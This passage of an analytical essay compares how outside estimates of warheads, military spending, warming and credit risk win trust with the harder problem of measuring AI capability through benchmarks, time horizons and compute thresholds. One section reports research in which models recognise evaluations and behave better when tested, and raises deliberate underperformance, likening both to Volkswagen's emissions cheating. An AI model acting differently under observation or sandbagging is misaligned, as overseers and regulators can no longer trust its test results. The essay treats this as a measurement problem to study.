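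The two numbers agree less closely than they appear to. Any reduction between 84.5 and 85.5 per cent rounds to 85, so the stockpile could have been anywhere from about 4,530 to 4,850 warheads. The government later disclosed a total of 4,804 for September 2013, so the Federation's estimate was probably about 3 per cent too low. But it was accurate enough to expose a mistake of several hundred warheads by someone who had access to the secret number.

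SIPRI is a counterexample to the idea that outside checks create trust, because newspapers print its estimate for China even though nobody outside SIPRI has been able to check it. Timing is also a problem for this idea, since governments signed a climate convention in 1992, long before the main comparison of old projections with later warming was published in 2020. Checks probably help a provider keep its reputation among specialists more than they help it gain one with the public.

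Rival producers have been valuable in climate science, where several groups publish temperature records and dozens run models. The Federation has no comparable competitor outside the intelligence agencies. SIPRI lost a rival in the US State Department. Cohen and Allen explain in *Ukraine arms transfers still tracked after US State Dept. kills report* that a 1994 law required the department to report on global military spending and arms transfers. In 2022 the department announced that its next report would be the last. SIPRI has since received more press coverage. Losing a rival can strengthen a provider's position because users have fewer alternatives, but it also makes users less likely to notice a mistake.

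### Officials who needed a number

Officials will quickly adopt a source when they have no other. No international body planned to count COVID-19 vaccinations, so the World Health Organization used figures from Our World in Data, a small charity.

Once officials use a provider's data, they can also help to improve it. In April 2024, according to SIPRI's annual report for that year, SIPRI and the UN's disarmament office trained officials from member states to prepare their countries' reports on military spending, which are among SIPRI's sources. The UN secretary-general's report that mentioned the training also cited SIPRI's database.

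The Federation's nuclear work began under much less friendly conditions. Officials suspected a leak and called in the *Nuclear Weapons Databook* researchers. That suspicion probably helped the book's reputation.

Credit ratings, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay, provide a cleaner test. John Moody published the first bond ratings in April 1909, when no regulation required anyone to use them. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024), in *The Value of Ratings*, found that the ratings still changed bond yields, the returns that investors demanded, and reduced the differences in what investors knew. Moody's customers evidently found the ratings informative before officials adopted them, so official adoption can follow from trust as well as produce it.

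### Repetition

A sceptic would say that people trust such figures because they need a number and everyone else uses the same one. Some very poor figures have become widely accepted this way. In WNYC Studios' *Sex, Drugs and Body Counts*, the political scientist Peter Andreas gives an example from the war in Bosnia in the early 1990s. Under pressure from journalists and other governments, the Bosnian government announced at a press conference that 200,000 to 250,000 people had died. People still remember that figure, although a research centre in Sarajevo found years later that the true number was probably about half that.

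Andreas also describes a US State Department claim that traffickers moved 600,000 to 800,000 people a year. Congress's auditors seriously questioned the method, but the press largely ignored them. *President Biden's "Fishy" Corruption Statistics Called Out*, a post on an anti-corruption blog, calls two similar figures "bogus", one putting the cost of corruption at $2.6 trillion a year and the other putting bribes at more than $1 trillion. The UN secretary-general had quoted both, attributing them to the World Economic Forum and the World Bank, and a former head of the campaign group Transparency International then repeated them.

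The sceptic can cite the better providers too. SIPRI counted more than 7,800 media outlets covering its spending data in the week of its April 2025 release, and few of their journalists can have checked the figures. City AM's *Confidence in ONS statistics remains high but data issues might pose problems* reported that 87 per cent of people trusted the ONS despite several well-known problems with its data. In October 2023, for example, the ONS had suspended its main employment estimates because too few people were answering the survey.

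Most people probably accept these figures because they are repeated so often. But repetition does not explain why the Federation's estimate was so close to the number disclosed in 2010, or why Muller's temperature record matched the old ones. Specialists had evidence that the figures were good, and some of their confidence presumably reached other users. The trafficking figure suggests that specialists' doubts may not reach them as easily.

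The better providers also had someone responsible for correcting their figures. The Federation roughly halved its estimate for China in 2006 when it received new information, and the IPCC withdrew its claim about the Himalayan glaciers. The Bosnian government had no method to revise and little reason to announce a lower death toll. To check whether a figure rests on more than repetition, readers can look for a producer who has changed it and explained why.

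### A trusted provider that failed

People usually look for precedents among organizations that succeeded, as all five of these did, which makes it hard to tell what caused their success. For example, all five publish their methods, but that explains very little if most forgotten providers did too. A provider that won trust and then failed is more informative.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, investors and regulators relied on Moody's and Standard & Poor's to grade bonds. The agencies gave their highest grade, triple-A, to thousands of securities backed by American home loans. According to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. Both companies eventually settled with the government over inflated mortgage ratings.

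The rating agencies failed even though they would have looked good in most rows of the table above. They had thousands of paying customers and at least one serious rival, and they took no position on policy. Regulators had used their ratings since the 1930s, and by 2008 Moody's had been rating bonds for almost a century. Some companies defaulted every year, which gave the agencies a regular outside check on their corporate bond ratings.

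The obvious difference is that borrowers paid for the ratings. Investors had originally paid, but Moody's began charging bond issuers instead in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used the four-year gap as a natural experiment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while it still charged investors, and rose to match them after it began charging issuers. They rose only for bonds where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, because it expected higher fees or because the bond's credit quality was low.

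*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting defaults after they began charging issuers. One possible reason is that companies give an agency more information when they pay for the rating. The study reinterprets the rise in ratings that Jiang and colleagues found as a sign that ratings became more informative.

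Both findings may be right. If an agency rated ordinary corporate bonds too generously, some of them would default within a few years, and investors would notice. Mortgage securities had no comparable record, since the newer kinds had never been through a nationwide fall in house prices. A few large banks also arranged many of the deals, so each bank was a more valuable customer than a company selling a single bond. Moody's employees told Congress that the company had put revenue and market share first after it went public. The conflict of interest had existed for more than thirty years, but it did the most damage where customers were powerful and mistakes took a long time to appear.

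Competition between rating agencies made this worse, because a bank that disliked one agency's rating could take its business to another. Climate centres do not compete for customers in this way, so a centre would not win business by projecting less warming.

Making readers pay would not completely remove conflicts of interest. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found that participants who rated companies for paying investors tended to favour those investors' financial positions. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who were likely to scrutinize the rating. A data provider that depends on its readers for money may likewise be tempted to tell them what they want to hear, unless some of them know enough to object.

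## Why AI capability is harder to measure than warheads or warming

There is no agreement on what a measure of AI capability would count, so nobody could publish a model's true capability the way a government could publish its number of warheads. A government may keep that number secret, but it exists, and publishing it would settle the question. Degrees of warming are just as definite, and so are bond outcomes. A company either repays its bond or defaults, so investors could eventually see whether Moody's had rated it well.

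This is mainly a problem for tests. AI's inputs, such as training compute, electrical power and investment, are measured in operations, megawatts and dollars. Outsiders often have to estimate these amounts, but they know what they are estimating, and public records of training compute cover models as far back as 1950.

### No common unit

ARC-AGI-3, a test that the nonprofit ARC Prize launched in March 2026, puts an AI model into unfamiliar games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve every game. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent, but ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz also show a score of 70.3 per cent for the same model.

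Both scores are correct. They differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what it remembers. In the standard set-up, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted set-up also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. The difference has been large for both of OpenAI's recent flagship models:

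| Model | Date (2026) | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.4 per cent | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 per cent | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2 per cent | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 per cent | 99.9 per cent |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3 per cent | 100 per cent |

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each of two set-ups, which produced twelve scores for one model, from 17.5 to 99.9 per cent. More effort did not always raise the score, since in the standard set-up the model scored 35.2 per cent with no extra reasoning and 17.5 per cent with a little.

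OpenAI had objected to the standard set-up in August. The Decoder reported that OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol with its own software, which kept the model's reasoning between steps, and said the model then beat Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize replied that it left out company-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. Strands Agents, a software maker, later reported 99.95 per cent for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness. Strands Agents was advertising a product and presumably used the public games, so its score is not comparable with the official ones.

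ARC Prize now publishes both results because the standard set-up shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, while the adapted one shows what a model can do with the software its maker designed for it. SIPRI had a similar reason for publishing China's military spending at two exchange rates. But readers tend to see only one number. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opened with the 99.9 per cent score, and The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that ARC Prize had published the lower score on the same day.

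Even with a fixed set-up, equal steps on a scale may not mean equal improvements. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that a claim such as "this model was a big leap" requires a scale on which each unit represents the same improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. He thinks AI has no such scale.

METR's time horizon comes closer than most measures to having a consistent unit, because it expresses AI ability in the hours a skilled person would need. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested whether those hours are consistent. METR's statistical model assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without that assumption, estimating the relationship from the data. Between about 2 and 30 minutes,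 extra time hardly affected difficulty, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes was about as hard for AI as one that takes 5. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian's paper also contains the best defence of the chart. When they plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it into hours, they got almost the same trend as METR. METR may therefore have measured the growth of ability about right, even where the label in hours is misleading.

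*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reached a compatible result by a different method. The pseudonymous author varied how METR's human times are calculated, since some tasks had few or no successful human attempts. Plausible errors could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but their doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. This makes sense because a constant error cancels out of a growth rate. If horizons of one, two and four hours are all 2.3 times too long, the true ones are about 26, 52 and 104 minutes, and they still double at each step. However, the error might not be constant, and if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, the doubling time could be wrong too. The author could not test this without more data.

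SIPRI gives similar advice about its spending figures, which it considers better for following one country over time than for comparing countries. Its trend-indicator value for arms transfers is also an invented unit, but SIPRI could base it on the production costs of known weapons, and no AI test has an equally solid starting point.

### Scales that run out

SIPRI's spending series goes back to 1949, whereas AI models went from their first scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark to a perfect score in eight months. In the spring, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored under 1 per cent, according to *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. By late November, ARC Prize listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic above 97 per cent. The previous version, ARC-AGI-2, stayed difficult for only a little longer. The best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified by December 2025 scored 37.6 per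 cent on it, and less than a year later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent.

A test cannot show which model is better when all of them score nearly zero, or how far the best model has surpassed the test when several score nearly 100.

METR's time horizon has no maximum in principle, but METR has few long tasks with which to measure it. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The problem began with weaker models. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, and the staff member explaining the estimate had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

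Nguyen and Fithian say the chart ended with Mythos in May 2026, 14 months after METR first published it. In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Writing longer tasks would help, but someone has to pay skilled people to spend days on each one.

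Old results are also hard to repeat. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it could not re-measure some older models because developers had withdrawn them. SIPRI can correct a figure for 1985 if it finds a better budget document, but outside researchers cannot run a new test on a model that its developer has withdrawn.

### Joining short tests into a long scale

Researchers try to get around this by combining many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They gave every model a capability, C, and every benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve:

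expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. Models that have taken several tests make it possible to place those tests on the same scale. Suppose an old test has a difficulty of 0, and both it and a new test have a slope of 2. Model X scores 88 per cent on the old test, so its capability is about 1. It scores only 12 per cent on the new test, so that test's difficulty is about 2. Model Y never took the old test but scores 88 per cent on the new one, so its capability is about 3. X and Y can now be compared, even though the old test would have been far too easy for Y.

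A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. SIPRI does something similar when it joins two spending series using the years that both cover. But both series measure military spending, while one benchmark may test coding and another may test interpreting photographs.

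The method works well enough to be useful. Its capability scores closely predicted METR's time horizons (R² = 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit), although the method doesn't use human completion times. The best models' scores rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

A capability scale's zero and unit size are arbitrary. For its published index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Celsius also has an arbitrary zero, so this does little harm by itself. Drift in the scale would be a bigger problem. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which uses a joined scale to track the price of AI services, guards against drift by first fitting a set of established "anchor" benchmarks and holding them fixed. This prevents newer benchmarks with few results from distorting the scale. The study also tests whether the link between generations has shifted.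 Epoch AI fits everything at once, so a model's index can change slightly when new results arrive for other models.

A single number also hides differences between kinds of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, while several of them did worse than predicted on one that used images. Their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Splitting a benchmark in two would also double its influence without adding any information. A panel choosing different tests could reasonably get a different ranking.

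They also tried using the scale as an alarm for sudden acceleration. In simulations, it usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also raised false alarms an average of 38 per cent of the time when the pace had not changed. They recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further rather than as proof. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast relied partly on a scale of this kind, which is a good reason for the estimate's wide range.

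Google DeepMind paid for the *Rosetta Stone* work, and two of its employees were among the five authors. The code is public, so others can refit the scale with different benchmarks, but many of the scores come from the models' developers. Epoch AI acknowledges that companies may report only flattering results, and adds scores from its own tests and from independent rankings.

### Training towards the test

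Publishing a benchmark can change later scores in a way that publishing a temperature record cannot change later temperatures, because developers can train models on similar tasks. The benchmark's questions and answers may also spread online and end up in training data, so that a model reproduces a memorized answer instead of working it out.

The usual defence is to keep the tasks secret. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that ARC Prize reports the leading scores only on tasks it has not published. METR also keeps some of its tasks private, and when it tests an open model through an outside service, it requires one that does not retain the data. Tasks are harder to keep secret when the model being tested is a company's own. Such a model usually runs on the company's computers, so the tester has to send the questions there and rely on an agreement about what happens to them.

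Keeping tasks secret also does not stop a developer from writing thousands of similar ones. *How to game the METR plot* points out that many of METR's longer tasks involved cybersecurity contests or training machine-learning models, and developers were already trying to improve their models at both for commercial reasons. Only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered most at the time, so solving one or two more could noticeably lengthen a model's time horizon. A developer could therefore raise its model's figure considerably without intending to cheat.

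A developer would reply that training on a task is how a model learns to do it. A model that has practised on thousands of hacking exercises may well be better at hacking, in which case its higher score on a hacking test is accurate. People go wrong when they treat that score as evidence of how well the model does other work.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure that gap. He used the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the task length at which models should succeed 80 per cent of the time, and compared this with data OpenAI and Google had released about work inside their companies. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

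Those ratios probably overstate the effect of training towards tests, because METR's tasks are also much tidier than real research. Naam also had to convert one index into another, and both companies chose what to measure and release. But this comparison is the right kind of check, because it uses work that nobody designed as a test. A government that wants to know whether AI can replace researchers should give this comparison more weight than another benchmark.

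Climate modellers had a milder form of this problem because their models were tuned to the past climate, but they could still publish a projection, wait, and compare it with what happened. The closest equivalent for AI is to write new tasks after a model is finished, as with the unsolved mathematical problems. Once developers have seen the new tasks, those can also influence the next model.

### When a model recognizes a test

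AI capability is harder to measure than temperature partly because AI models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and may behave differently as a result. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use and asked them to judge which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92.

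That experiment asked the models directly whether they were being tested. Anthropic instead measured how often a model brought up the possibility unprompted, and reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13 per cent of conversations with an automated tester. The model may have recognized other tests without saying so. When the researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognition, the model behaved somewhat worse in some of the tests, so part of its good behaviour may have depended on recognizing that it was being tested.

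A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested matters most for tests of behaviour, such as whether it will deceive its user. Tests of ability are less vulnerable as long as the model tries its best, because recognizing a mathematics exam does not supply the answers. If the model deliberately did badly, the test could still underestimate its ability, and the score alone would not reveal this.

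Volkswagen's diesel cars had a similar flaw. Engineers had programmed them to detect laboratory emissions tests and pollute less during them, and American researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. Developers can likewise examine how AI models behave in real use, but that evidence comes only after a model is released or the company has begun using it internally, and outsiders can see it only if the developer shares it.

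States also try to hide from observers. India timed its preparations for nuclear tests in 1998 to avoid American satellites. But people hid that work, and an analyst could look for other traces of it. An AI model's reaction to being watched, by contrast, is part of the behaviour the tester is trying to measure.

None of this affects estimates of training compute or data-centre capacity. A company can conceal a building's purpose, but the building uses the same amount of electricity whether or not a satellite is observing it.

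### Numbers that trigger legal duties

Legal triggers create the opposite difficulty, mainly for compute, because legislators have used compute in their rules. The EU has a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ FLOP to decide which models it covers. A company just below a threshold avoids extra duties, so it has a reason to care which compute counts toward it.

An operation is a clear unit, but developers and regulators can still disagree about which operations count towards a model's training total. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁴ to generate some of its training data with a second model. The first figure is below the European threshold, but the total is above it. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally require developers to include the computing used to generate such data, while SB 53 includes later fine-tuning.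 Regulators still rely heavily on the developer to calculate the total because outside estimates are too imprecise.

Companies have already designed products around a similar rule. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded certain limits, including one on how fast they exchange data. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 chip with a connection slow enough to comply. Nvidia's measurements were accurate and the A800 was legal, but the limit no longer separated the chips officials wanted to block from those they were willing to allow. The government tightened the rules a year later.

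A fixed compute threshold can become a poor guide to capability even if everyone reports honestly. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁵ FLOP in one year could be matched with about 1.7 × 10²⁴ the next year and 2.8 × 10²³ the year after, far below the threshold. The estimate is very uncertain, with results for different model families ranging from no improvement to fiftyfold. But any substantial improvement will eventually let capable models fall below the threshold, and the European Commission has the power to change it for this reason.

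Compute is still arguably the best available basis for a legal limit. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and staying under the limit usually means accepting a weaker model. The largest developers also use so much compute that small changes in how it is counted will not bring them under the limit. A limit based on a benchmark would be easier to manipulate, since a developer could choose a set-up that lowers its model's score. GPT-6.2 Astra would exceed a limit of 80 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in one set-up and fall below it in the other.

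Some company policies already use test results as triggers, such as Anthropic's threshold for a doubling in the pace of progress. Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic appeared to have crossed this threshold, four days before the company announced that it had. Anthropic itself measured its progress, interpreted the result and decided when its rule applied.

Arms control had a similar problem. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, so a country could deploy more weapons under the same limit by relying on bombers. But both governments had agreed to the rule, and the Federation of American Scientists could publish its own count beside the official one. A regulator that uses compute could likewise keep the legal compute total separate from its estimate of what the model can do, so that a company that changes the total does not automatically change the estimate.
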